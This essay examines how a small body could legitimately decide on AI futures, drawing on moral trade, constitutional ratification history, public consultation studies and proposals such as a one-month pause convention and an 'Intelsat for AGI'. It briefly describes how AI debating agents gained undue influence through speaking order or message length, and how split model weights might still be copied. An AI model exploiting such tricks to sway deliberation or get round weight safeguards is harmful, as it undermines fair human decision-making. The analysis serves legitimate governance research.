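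Altruists might make such a threat. Someone convinced that billions of digital minds are suffering could think that helping them justified a medicine shortage. The board can adopt a rule that gains will be measured against an unspent fund, whatever anyone threatens. On paper, this removes the reward for making threats, but it can't stop frightened members from changing their votes. The only protection against that is to keep members from controlling anything they could use against the others, or to give that control to someone outside the board.

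### Dividing the resources

Some disputes don't require a single answer. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, from the Happier Lives Institute, discusses a donor torn between global health and the long-term future. If she thinks the view favouring global health is 60 per cent likely to be true, one natural proposal is that she give global health 60 per cent of her donations. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already use something like this rule to distribute billions of dollars. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a version in which each view receives its share and can then bargain with the others.

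On the board, the five would control 56 per cent of the fund, the three 33 per cent and the lone member 11 per cent. If value rises in step with spending, and each camp funds its first choice, the camps get the same value as they got on average from the lottery (6.8, 4.8 and 1.3). But they avoid the gamble, and they can still pool their shares to pay for Z. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, under the Nash formula, splitting a budget is no better than tossing a weighted coin for the whole of it, though most people who want to split a budget would refuse the coin.

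The method works only for things that can be divided. The board could divide money or asteroids, but not a law against owning digital minds. A permanent division would also fix the shares according to who happened to sit on the board that year, so leases would be safer than ownership.

### Moral trade

Camps can also exchange favours across different questions. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better for it. People with opposite views can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity, they can both send the money to Oxfam instead of cancelling each other out. In 2012 a website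 called Repledge offered to match opposing political donations in this way, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

The obvious thing for board members to trade is votes. The three could support a health programme in return for votes to ban cruelty to digital minds. When two camps each want the other's help with a single joint project, Ord suggests a coin toss or a side payment, such as a donation to the loser's favourite cause.

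Each side has to trust the other to keep the bargain, which is fairly easy when both votes take place on the same day. It is harder to know what the other side would have done without the bargain. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria has gained nothing from the trade. A body whose members hand in sealed judgements before each debate has some evidence of this, because the judgements record how each member meant to vote. But members who expected to trade might record opposition they didn't feel, so that they could get something in return for dropping it. Ord mentions a similar danger, that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

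A trade between people with different moral views improves the world only according to those who make it. Ord thinks harm to other people's values is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but in a small body most of the world's views are absent. The deal at Philadelphia that protected the slave trade until 1808 suited both groups of delegates who made it, and enslaved people had no part in it. To keep vote trading from replacing argument, a body should allow it only after the debate, and publish the terms.

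### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, applies the same ideas to everyone. He considers someone who wants the long-term future to go well by their own values and is tempted to give an AGI those values. They may be unable to because other people will build it, they may think it coercive and wrong, or they may see that if everybody tried it, people would race to build AGI first and destroy a great deal of value on the way. John's next-best option is to align AGI to a process that responds to all of every person's values, including how strongly they hold them.

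He argues that giving everyone some influence avoids an arbitrary dictator and stops 51 per cent of people from getting everything. It also hedges against moral error, since a mistaken view can't take over completely. He adds that a few uses of resources may be vastly more valuable than all the others. If everyone has some influence, part of the future will probably go to those uses, whereas a single ruler might miss them entirely.

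This argument is weaker for someone who cares only about the average outcome. If one person in 100 has the right values, a guaranteed 1 per cent of the resources is worth the same, on average, as a 1 per cent chance that a randomly chosen ruler who controls everything has those values. The case for deep democracy then rests on avoiding the gamble and on the gains from trade.

In the online discussion of the post, one reader asked how the process would protect the 1 per cent of people who might care about wild animal suffering if 49 per cent wanted to spread nature. John said he favoured something like Nash bargaining, with everyone rating outcomes from 1 to 10. The two groups might agree to spread plants without animals that can suffer, or to spread nature with protections for the animals' welfare. If the two groups wanted exact opposites, their preferences would partly cancel out, so the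 1 per cent would only slightly reduce the spread of nature.

Another objection was that deep democracy isn't neutral, since whoever builds it is still choosing to value the inclusion of everyone else's values. John agreed. He also accepted that each person would get a worse outcome than the one they would choose. One critic thought an AGI with his own values would probably be kinder to everyone than one that averaged what people want now. Another doubted that a ruler who had a reasonable moral view, was uncertain and cared about other people would do worse by acting on that view than by giving up influence. John answered that deep democracy should be compared with the default, which may be a wasteful conflict or a dictator whom most people oppose. A large majority could prefer a compromise to that. He conceded that someone who already had a lot of power might find it worthwhile to gamble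 on getting all of it, though they would risk a wasteful race and being shut out as punishment.

This is a good answer for people who don't expect to win, which is nearly everyone. It is a much weaker answer for a deciding body that has already won, because its members would need a principled reason not to impose their values. John also has no worked-out answer to the problem of the disagreement point. A reader who had tried Nash bargaining in a simulated moral parliament reported that the results were very sensitive to the disagreement point, and that anyone content with the default gained disproportionate power. John replied that he hadn't given this much thought and expected the process would have to sacrifice someone's interests or one of its own aims.

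Deep democracy also shows that a compromise among nine people can fail to reflect the views of everyone else. The only member who cares about wild animals got 4 out of 10 because she had one seat. If half the world agreed with her, the board could follow every one of these methods correctly and still choose something that half the world would reject.

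## How a draft becomes binding

A small body can put the text of its compromise to people outside the group to find out whether half the world would reject it. It has to decide whose approval it needs, and whether to ask while the text can still change.

### Philadelphia

In February 1787 Congress endorsed a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the 13 American states. Any revision needed the approval of Congress and of every state legislature. This rule had already proved nearly unworkable. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked a plan to let Congress tax imports, though nearly all the other states had accepted it. In 1787 Rhode Island sent nobody to the convention in Philadelphia.

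The delegates replaced both the Articles and the rule for changing them. Under their draft, once nine states had approved the Constitution, it would take effect among the states that had approved it. They bypassed the state legislatures, which would lose power under the new text, and asked each state to elect a ratifying convention. George Mason argued that legislatures owed their existence to the state constitutions and so had no power to ratify.

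James Madison defended the delegates' actions in the 40th essay of *The Federalist*, a newspaper series that argued for ratification. He wrote that they had only made a recommendation, which was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" unless the people approved it. That is a good defence for a drafting body that has exceeded its instructions, provided the ratifiers are free to refuse.

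The states were less free to refuse than Madison implied. Under unanimity, a state could keep the old arrangement by refusing, but the nine-state rule meant it would be left on its own if nine others had approved. In bargaining theory terms, the drafters had moved the disagreement point, which is the outcome a party gets if it refuses. New Hampshire became the ninth state to approve in June 1788. New York followed a month later by 30 votes to 27, although about two thirds of its delegates had arrived opposed. Rhode Island's voters rejected the text by more than ten to one, in a poll that its supporters boycotted. The state's convention gave in by 34 votes to 32 in 1790, after the US Senate had voted to cut off the state's trade.

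The ratifiers did win amendments. The Philadelphia delegates had voted down a proposal for a second convention to consider the states' amendments. But in Massachusetts the text passed by 187 votes to 168 only after its supporters agreed to recommend changes, and other states copied the arrangement. The new Congress proposed 12 amendments, and by the end of 1791 the states had ratified the ten now known as the Bill of Rights. Some people who disliked the text could vote for it because it included a workable amendment process. None of this helped the people harmed by the slave trade bargain, because they had no vote at either stage.

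A charter on AI could also take effect among its first nine signatories, so that one holdout couldn't stop the rest. But if those signatories controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would face far more pressure to sign than Rhode Island did, so later signatures would be poor evidence of agreement.

### The United Nations Charter

In the autumn of 1944, officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on an outline for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. The next spring, delegates from fifty states met in San Francisco to finish the text. By then the main structure was in place. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the US and Britain had done most of the work on that structure, and the four drafting powers could veto any amendment a smaller state proposed.

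The smaller states objected most to the Security Council veto, which would let each permanent member block any decision that wasn't procedural. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted that the great powers needed a veto over military action, since they would do the fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. He suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) describes the American senator Tom Connally's reply. He told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the charter. He then ripped up his copy. The veto passed by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

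The smaller states achieved more by asking a question than by voting. They sent the great powers a list of 23 questions, including who decides whether a matter is procedural. In response, the Soviet foreign minister announced that the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute. The Americans had publicly assumed the opposite. An American envoy raised the disagreement with Stalin in Moscow, Stalin gave way, and the Council has been free to discuss disputes ever since. Campaigning groups also won some changes, including a human rights commission and a formal role for non-governmental organisations, but the great powers ignored them on security and the veto.

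The drafters paid much closer attention to the US Senate, which had to approve the UN Charter by a two-thirds majority. In 1919 the Senate had refused to join the League of Nations after President Wilson rejected a reservation that 35 of the 49 Republican senators wanted. Franklin Roosevelt brought leading Republicans into the planning early and put them in the delegation. The State Department posted the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people, and between December 1944 and March 1945 the share of Americans who had heard of the proposals rose from 43 to 60 per cent. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Harry Truman, by then president, thought the Charter could not have passed without the Security Council veto.

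The Charter would come into force only when all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, so any one of the five, but no other single state, could stop it from taking effect. James concludes that the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, though he shows that much else about the veto might have gone differently. France, for example, at first signalled that it didn't want a permanent seat. Countries able to build advanced AI by themselves would have similar leverage over an AI treaty. Other countries would do best to join the early drafting, because by the time of the large conference they may be able to change only what the leading powers haven't settled among themselves.

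### Iceland

Iceland's politicians began work on a new constitution after the country's banks collapsed in 2008. In 2010 a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen by lot, listed the values the constitution should reflect. Voters then elected 25 drafters from 522 candidates, with a turnout of about 37 per cent. Members of parliament could not stand. The Supreme Court annulled the election over faults in how officials ran it, and parliament then appointed almost exactly the same people.

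The council posted its drafts online as it worked, and the public sent in about 3,600 comments and 370 formal suggestions. In *When Does Public Participation Make a Difference?* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Hudson traced every proposal and found that almost 10 per cent changed the text, mostly in the chapter on rights. All 25 members approved the draft in July 2011. In October 2012 just under half of eligible voters voted on it, and about two thirds of those wanted it to be the basis of a new constitution.

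But the referendum was only advisory. The Icelandic council could not bypass the legislature as the Philadelphia delegates had, because under the existing constitution an amendment has to pass parliament, then pass again unchanged after a general election. Parliament broke up in 2013 without voting on the draft, and parties that opposed it won the election. Some of the resistance was about quality, since the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, found parts of the text vague and the proposed institutions complicated. But excluding politicians from the drafting also left few people in parliament with a reason to defend the result.

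A scale from Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, helps to describe what went wrong. It measures how much power an authority, such as a company or a government, has handed to a democratic process:

- **Level 0:** the authority decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the public's recommendations inform the authority, which interprets them as it likes.
- **Level 2:** the public process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand.
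- **Level 3:** the result is binding.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

Icelanders who voted in 2012 could easily have thought they were at level 2 or 3, but in law they were at level 1. Most public consultation by AI companies is also at level 1. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system, and later used one of the resulting clauses to train a model it released. A body should announce the level before asking for opinions. Iceland's parliament could at least have promised to vote on the draft by a certain date.

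### What public participation changes

Iceland may be close to the best case for public influence on a draft. In *The Veil of Participation* (2021), Hudson compared Iceland's constitution-making with that of Brazil and South Africa and found that strong parties used little of what the public sent them. Iceland's independent drafters could accept good suggestions because they had no party line to defend. But their independence also left them without allies in parliament, so drafters who are freer to use public suggestions may find it harder to get their draft enacted.

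Egypt's 2012 constitution went wrong in another way. In *Crowdsourcing the Egyptian Constitution* (2016), Tofigh Maboudi and Ghazal Nadi studied more than 650,000 online votes and comments on the draft and found that articles with low public approval were more likely to change. But most non-Islamist politicians boycotted the process, and the army suspended the constitution about six months after voters approved it.

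The broadest evidence comes from *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), by Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi, which covers 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. It rates how far the public took part in drafting, debate and ratification, and compares this with how democratic each country was afterwards. Countries with more participation became more democratic. Participation in drafting mattered much more than participation in ratification, and a final referendum did not make up for excluding the public from drafting. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, since governments that are already becoming more democratic are also more likely to let the public take part.

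Taking part doesn't reliably make people accept the result. In *Distrusting Democrats* (2008), the political scientist Devra Moehler reports on a survey of 820 Ugandans after a nationwide consultation on their constitution. Those who had taken part in the consultation knew more about the constitution but trusted their institutions less, and they were no more likely to support the text. People mostly followed the views of local leaders. In Chile, an elected convention of 155 members accepted proposals from the public, but voters rejected its draft in 2022 by 62 per cent to 38.

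A body should consult people early if it wants them to improve the text, but it shouldn't expect consultation to win their consent. It also needs to include influential opponents in the drafting, even though they will slow it down.

### Using AI to consult more people

No drafting body could read 650,000 comments carefully, and most people would never send one. AI agents that speak for individuals, like those on the Habermolt site, might help with both problems. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to divide budgets among AI safety priorities using three methods. Each participant argued directly with four AI agents, sent an agent to argue for them after an interview, and gave their views to an AI that decided alone.

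Participants liked arguing for themselves best, with an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The rating for sending an agent was thus about halfway between the other two. It was 68 per cent of the way from the lowest score to the highest on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 per cent on questions about fairness. However, nobody debated with other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly between the two.

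The same researchers ran 5,947 debates in which the agents represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later or were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those built on Mistral Large had the least. Someone who knew this could gain influence without having a better argument. To prevent this, a body that used such agents would have to give everyone the same model and message length, and vary the speaking order.

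An earlier trial had produced agreement too easily. In 1,000 debates about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the debating agents agreed on a written policy at the first opportunity every time, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with it. The researchers switched to budgets because budgets forced somebody to lose. A drafting body could make the same mistake by asking people whether AI should "benefit everyone" instead of asking what they would give up for it.

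Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who lose a decision to accept it as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase it. In the study, 181 people voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half saw a chart of other participants and could click on it to hear people describe their experiences in their own voices. Everyone then learned that all three decisions had gone against them.

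People who saw the chart trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. They also understood the decisions better, and there was weaker evidence that they were more willing to comply, but they did not change their minds about the policies. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust. The chart had much less effect on people who had been interviewed, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had put more into the process and so resented losing more.

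The researchers chose the profiles to match the result, so someone who supported a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and someone who opposed it saw the reverse. The chart raised trust in a decision nobody had made, so it could do the same for a bad decision by a real body. Anyone who used such a tool to explain a decision would need an outsider to check that the profiles shown were a fair sample.

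The need for speed also limits what a body can ask the public to decide. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies of ordinary citizens are good at setting values and judging afterwards whether officials respected them, but are too slow to handle an emergency. Assemblies could still decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency.

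### A one-month convention

In a note that Forethought published as unfinished work, MacAskill proposes holding a convention at the start of an intelligence explosion, when time would be very short. The US would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point, and a panel of experts would decide when it had come, using technical benchmarks and economic indicators. Any country that verifiably paused too, and didn't try to steal AI systems, could send delegates. They would spend the month drafting treaties on further AI development, space resources, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, the protection of democracy, and any other issues that had come up by then.

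The timing is the main idea. The threshold should come late enough that leaders take the danger seriously and AI can help with the drafting. It should also come early enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the others, so that a refusal to supply essential equipment, for instance, would still be an effective threat. Even so, MacAskill expects the US to make the final decisions. He lists seven objections:

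| Objection | MacAskill's reply |
|---|---|
| The plan is a sketch, and the League of Nations also sounded good as a sketch | Narrower treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, have worked better |
| The US could take all the power by carrying on, so it won't pause | Pausing costs it little and lowers the risk of theft, supply cuts or attack |
| Leaders who see the explosion coming will act anyway, and the others won't pause | Advocates can help more leaders to see it coming |
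| The treaties will have no force once the US has all the power | The US may keep to them anyway, and they could include means of enforcement |
| The plan helps only if AI takes off over months or a few years | That is the likeliest speed, and a convention does little harm if progress is slower |
| A month may be longer than the leader's lead | The lead will probably be longer, but the plan could fail here |
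| Rivals get another month to steal the leading system | They should gain more by taking part |

The fourth objection is the most serious. Massachusetts and the US Senate could extract concessions because the drafters needed their approval. Other countries might lose that kind of leverage over the US within months, and a treaty would protect them only if its enforcement mechanisms were working before the pause ended.

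A month is also very short. The Philadelphia convention took nearly four months, and the San Francisco conference took two even though an American planning committee had met 45 times in nine months several years earlier. MacAskill expects people to do much of the work in advance, as they often do for national constitutions. Whoever writes the advance drafts could then have as much influence as the four powers had at Dumbarton Oaks.

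MacAskill's outline has no timetable for ratification, which may take longer than the drafting. The UN Charter came into force four months after the delegates signed it, even with overwhelming support in the Senate. If the pause ended after a month, AI development would restart before the treaties were approved. The US could instead promise to continue the pause until the treaties came into force or the Senate rejected them, but that would be a much bigger promise than the one he thinks is politically feasible.

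One reader also pointed out that the panel might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never came while the dangers of gradual progress built up. MacAskill thinks the best alternative to waiting is to start writing the actual rules now. He prefers to wait because people will know more later and have better AI advice, though he thinks a planned convention would also encourage earlier rules. The two plans fit together well, since governments could agree on basic rules now, use the convention to revise them, and fall back on them if the convention failed.

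### Intelsat for AGI

A treaty could also create a lasting organisation to build the technology. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite project. Its nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and countries that refused to stop training them would lose all trade in AI.

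Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership. The US would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries that keep to the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

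The US could therefore block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. But the second condition is missing from the draft treaty attached to the proposal. The omission matters because, if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just enough to make major decisions by itself.

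The original Intelsat gave its smaller members similar protection. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in 1964, but important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these decisions, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so that the Europeans couldn't block them forever. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped the US share of the votes at 40 per cent.

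The US accepted that loss of power because everybody had expected its technical lead to shrink. It had traded later influence for speed and early control. With AGI, the lead might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the US may then be less willing to make the trade. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, but five years after AGI could be far too late to bargain with whoever controls it. It would be safer for the first treaty to include the lower US share and bring it into effect automatically on a fixed date, so that the US would need the others' consent to keep its majority.

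The proposal also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the US, leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) would be encrypted and split between the founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to reassemble them. These measures would mean the smaller founders didn't have to rely on promises alone, but the weights have to be usable while the model is running, and whoever guards the machines it runs on might copy them.

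Forethought admits that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. That may be true, but this membership makes the project a bargain between countries that have something to withhold, and the nine founders can't consent on behalf of anyone else.

### Leaving room for change

The people who draft a founding text know less about its effects than anyone who lives under it later. This is the main reason to allow amendments, and it is especially strong for a charter on AI, which the drafters would have to write before seeing most of what it governs. Two other reasons are that later generations never agreed to the text, and that people accept a flawed draft more readily if they can hope to fix it, as Massachusetts showed.

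Very strict amendment rules don't protect the text well. The Articles of Confederation required unanimity for amendments, and the delegates bypassed them after only six years in force. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that only about half of national constitutions since 1789 had lasted more than nine years, and that those easier to amend tended, up to a point, to last longer.

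The delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 broke the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, and the new government worked because people chose to obey it. If machines enforced a charter, people could not replace it this way.

The usual mistake is to let those who benefit from a rule block its repeal. Amendments to the UN Charter must be ratified by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto. Truman told the San Francisco delegates that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". The Council has since grown from 11 members to 15, but the five vetoes remain. The smaller states won a clause that, after ten years, let the members call a review conference without the permanent members' unanimous consent. No such conference has met, and all five permanent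 members would still have had to ratify its proposals. Similarly, the US Constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

A good counterargument is that some promises are worthless if a later majority can cancel them. A country that gives up its own AI programme in return for a share of the benefits needs to know that the others won't vote the share away. Minorities need the same assurance about their basic rights. The drafters could make a short list of such guarantees that can be changed only with the consent of those they protect, and let two thirds of the ratifiers amend everything else. For the larger changes, they could require two votes with an election in between, as Iceland does.

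As with votes inside the body, amendments that nobody could undo need stricter treatment. The charter could let the ordinary two-thirds majority give digital minds a vote for ten years, but rule out any amendment that settled the question forever, however many people supported it.

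## Who can question, correct or dismiss the body

If a charter forbids permanent amendments, someone still has to notice when the body makes one and have the power to respond. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe accountability as the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they haven't. Whoever holds that right also needs information about what the body has done.

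Suppose the charter bans claims on asteroids before 2040, and the body secretly grants one to a friendly company. The ban is the standard, and an observer's report supplies the information. A court can rule that the members broke the ban, and they can lose their seats. Nobody would know about the claim without the observer, and the members could ignore the ruling if they didn't risk losing their seats.

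Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances. The US president's veto is a check because it stops a bill before it becomes law, while impeachment is a form of accountability because it punishes an official for past actions. Fear of punishment may deter people beforehand, but accountability always comes after the fact. This is a serious limitation for a body that can make permanent decisions, since dismissing its members wouldn't reverse those decisions. Accountability can therefore support, but not replace, the outside approval that irreversible steps need.

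### Seven ways to hold a body to account

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that operate in world politics even though there is no world democracy. The table applies them to the three kinds of body.

| Mechanism | Advisory body | Drafting body | Deciding body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors dismiss subordinates | Controls the staff, not the members | Controls the staff, not the members | Controls the staff, not the members |
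| Supervisory: an outside organisation directs the body or removes its leaders | Strong, but a patron may punish unwelcome advice | Strong until the draft is finished | Weak unless the supervisor controls something the body needs |
| Fiscal: funders withhold money | Strong, with the same danger | Fairly weak, since drafting is short and cheap | Fails once the body controls enough wealth of its own |
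| Legal: courts punish breaches of the law | Covers fraud and bribery | Can also annul a faulty selection, as in Iceland | Works only while those with force obey the courts |
| Market: investors and customers leave | Hardly applies | Hardly applies | Can restrain a company's board while it has rivals |
| Peer: similar organisations stop cooperating | Strong | Useful during drafting | Weak if the body has no equals |
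| Reputational: people think less of the body | Strong, since it can only persuade | Strong until ratification | Weak if the body no longer needs anyone's support |

Reputation can restrain people who mean well. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from sinking its Brent Spar oil installation, claiming that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation, but Greenpeace later had to admit that its figure was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower estimate. Grant and Keohane use the case to show that people who see themselves as guardians of the public interest can abuse their power too. An advisory body that made such a mistake would find it harder to persuade people to accept its next report.

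A drafting body may disband before anyone sees how its text works in practice, so the threat of dismissal does little to restrain it. The main check on it is the ratifiers' power to refuse the draft.

The bodies that make decisions are the hardest to hold to account. Before the Iraq war of 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate. The US could go ahead anyway because it had its own army and money and enough support at home. Grant and Keohane conclude that those who want to hold the powerful to account need power themselves. A board that controlled the leading AI system might depend on outsiders even less than the US did, and outsiders would have to secure their power over the board before it gained that control.

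Stronger sanctions can also make decisions worse. Stephenson and Gersen (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, discuss cases in which even rational citizens reward bad actions because they lack information. Suppose releasing an AI system has a 95 per cent chance of bringing a benefit worth 1 and a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. The expected value is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

so the body should refuse. But if the public sees only results, members who approve the release will look wise 95 per cent of the time. Members who block it will seem to have cost everyone a benefit, because nobody sees the disaster they may have prevented. A public that could dismiss members at will would gradually replace the cautious ones. It would be safer to let an outside panel judge them on the evidence they had when they voted.

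### Those who grant power and those who live under it

The panel also needs to know whose complaints count. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, from a participation model, in which they answer to those their decisions affect. A national election serves both models because the voters grant the power and live under the laws.

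Outside the nation state, the people who give a body its power are often not the people it affects. Governments created and fund the World Bank, and the largest funders control its executive board. Grant and Keohane mention that senior officials who severely antagonise the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. Under the delegation model, this is accountability working as it should. Yet poor people affected by the Bank's projects have no comparable power over its staff. Funders and affected people can therefore both sincerely demand "more accountability" while wanting opposite things.

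An AI company's board that answers to its investors has the same problem. A self-appointed body has a different problem, because nobody delegated power to it and nobody has an established right to take that power away. The participation model doesn't easily solve this, since there is no organised world public to judge the body. Grant and Keohane cite surveys from the 1990s in which only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

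The two models also leave open how much freedom the body should have. An agent should do what the people who appointed him want. A trustee should perform the duties of an office, even if that means defying public opinion, as a judge may. The body should be a trustee, because its members would have no reason to deliberate if they had to follow instructions. So it should be possible to dismiss them for taking a bribe, hiding evidence or exceeding the mandate, but not for reaching an unpopular conclusion about digital minds.

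### Acting for people who cannot impose sanctions

Many of those affected would be too weak to punish a breach of duty. In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein proposed a second-best solution called surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts for people who can't impose sanctions.

Dania (2021) explains in *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* that the surrogate can negotiate the standard, find out whether the powerful party has met it, or impose the sanction. In 1997 campaigners gathered evidence about conditions in Nicaraguan clothing factories, and an American television programme showed those conditions to the companies' customers. The workers were too poor and too easily replaced to do this alone.

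Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability, in which a third party punishes a power holder on behalf of the people affected, is usually worse than the ordinary kind because those people have no power over the surrogate. In one of her examples, a charity may punish the World Bank for failing to compensate Chinese peasants, but the peasants can't punish the charity if it misrepresents them.

People who don't exist yet can't correct a surrogate who speaks for them, and the surrogate may be dead by the time they are born. Living people, such as peasants, can at least complain, and a journalist can ask for their views. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, suggests that the written requirements of the role could stand in for future people, so that living people judge whether the holder has met those requirements.

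This works only if the living can check whether the requirements are met. Like Goodin, Thompson would protect future people's powers instead of guessing at their wishes. The holder would have to leave them at least as able to make collective decisions as present citizens are. A judge doesn't need to know how people in 2300 would vote on an issue to tell whether a clause stops them from voting on it.

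Thompson's model is the tribune of the plebs in the Roman Republic, who protected ordinary citizens and stood apart from the other authorities. At the height of the office's power, a tribune could veto laws and force the legislature to consider his proposals. He usually served one fixed term and answered to nobody while in office. A tribune for future people could have the power to delay any irreversible step by the body and demand a public answer from it. It would be unwise to let her dismiss members, because the people she served could never dismiss her. An unlimited veto would create a similar problem, so an outside assembly should be able to end the delay.

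### Three kinds of self-interest

Both surrogates and members may have interests of their own. Elster divides these into personal, group and institutional interests, and the remedies differ for each kind.

A personal interest concerns the member's own money, safety or career. During talks on a new constitution in 1989, Hungary's Communist leaders insisted on a strong constitutional court because they expected it to strike down any laws a freely elected parliament might pass to punish them. Parliament later passed such laws, and the court struck them down. Exposing the leaders' motive would not have been enough to reject the proposal, since a strong court may well be good for a country. A member of the body who owns shares in an AI company has an obvious personal interest, and so does one who hopes to work there next year.

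Elster finds that in constitution-making, group interest, meaning the advantage of a party, state or movement, usually matters more than personal interest. At Philadelphia, many delegates who held government debt voted against their own financial interest on whether the new government should take over that debt, while the interests of their states weighed heavily throughout. A register of shareholdings would therefore reveal only the less important kind of interest. Groups can also act against their own interest, as the German Social Democrats did in 1919 when they gave women the vote although they expected to lose by it.

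A member's institutional interest is whatever benefits the institution they belong to. In April 1814, after Napoleon's defeat, his senators drafted a constitution that gave themselves strong political powers and extravagant economic privileges. The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII could reject the senators' demands. A body of altruists is more likely to extend its own time in office than to grant itself estates.

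Members can deal with a personal financial interest by selling their shares, and splitting appointments among rival institutions limits any one group's influence. Neither remedy helps with the body's institutional interest in preserving and expanding itself, because every member shares it. A mandate that forbids the body to set its own term should therefore also forbid it to set its own budget and powers.

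Asking members with a conflict of interest to step aside can have the wrong effect when a motion needs a high number of votes to pass. Suppose a motion needs 20 votes out of 25, and six members own shares in a company that would lose by it. If all six step aside, only 19 members can vote, so the motion fails and their shares are protected. The body needs substitutes, chosen in advance in the same way as the members, to vote in their place.

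### The self-denying decree of 1791

People who design an office may want to hold it. If they expect to sit in the new legislature, for example, they have a reason to make it too powerful. The simplest remedy is to bar them from the offices they create.

On 16 May 1791, the members of the French constituent assembly made themselves ineligible for the first legislature under the new constitution. Robespierre had proposed the rule. Elster quotes a biographer who called the members "drunk with disinterestedness", but he adds that some of them acted from vanity, malice or a desire to derail the revolution. An extreme sacrifice can also be a convenient way to remove rivals, since they have to make it too.

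The new legislature, which met in October 1791, included no one who had spent the previous two years writing the constitution. It declared war on Austria in April 1792, and by August the monarchy, and with it the constitution, had fallen. The decree that barred the old members was not the only cause, since the king had tried to flee the country in June 1791 and many of his subjects no longer trusted him. But it removed everyone who had practical experience of a national assembly and knew why each clause was there.

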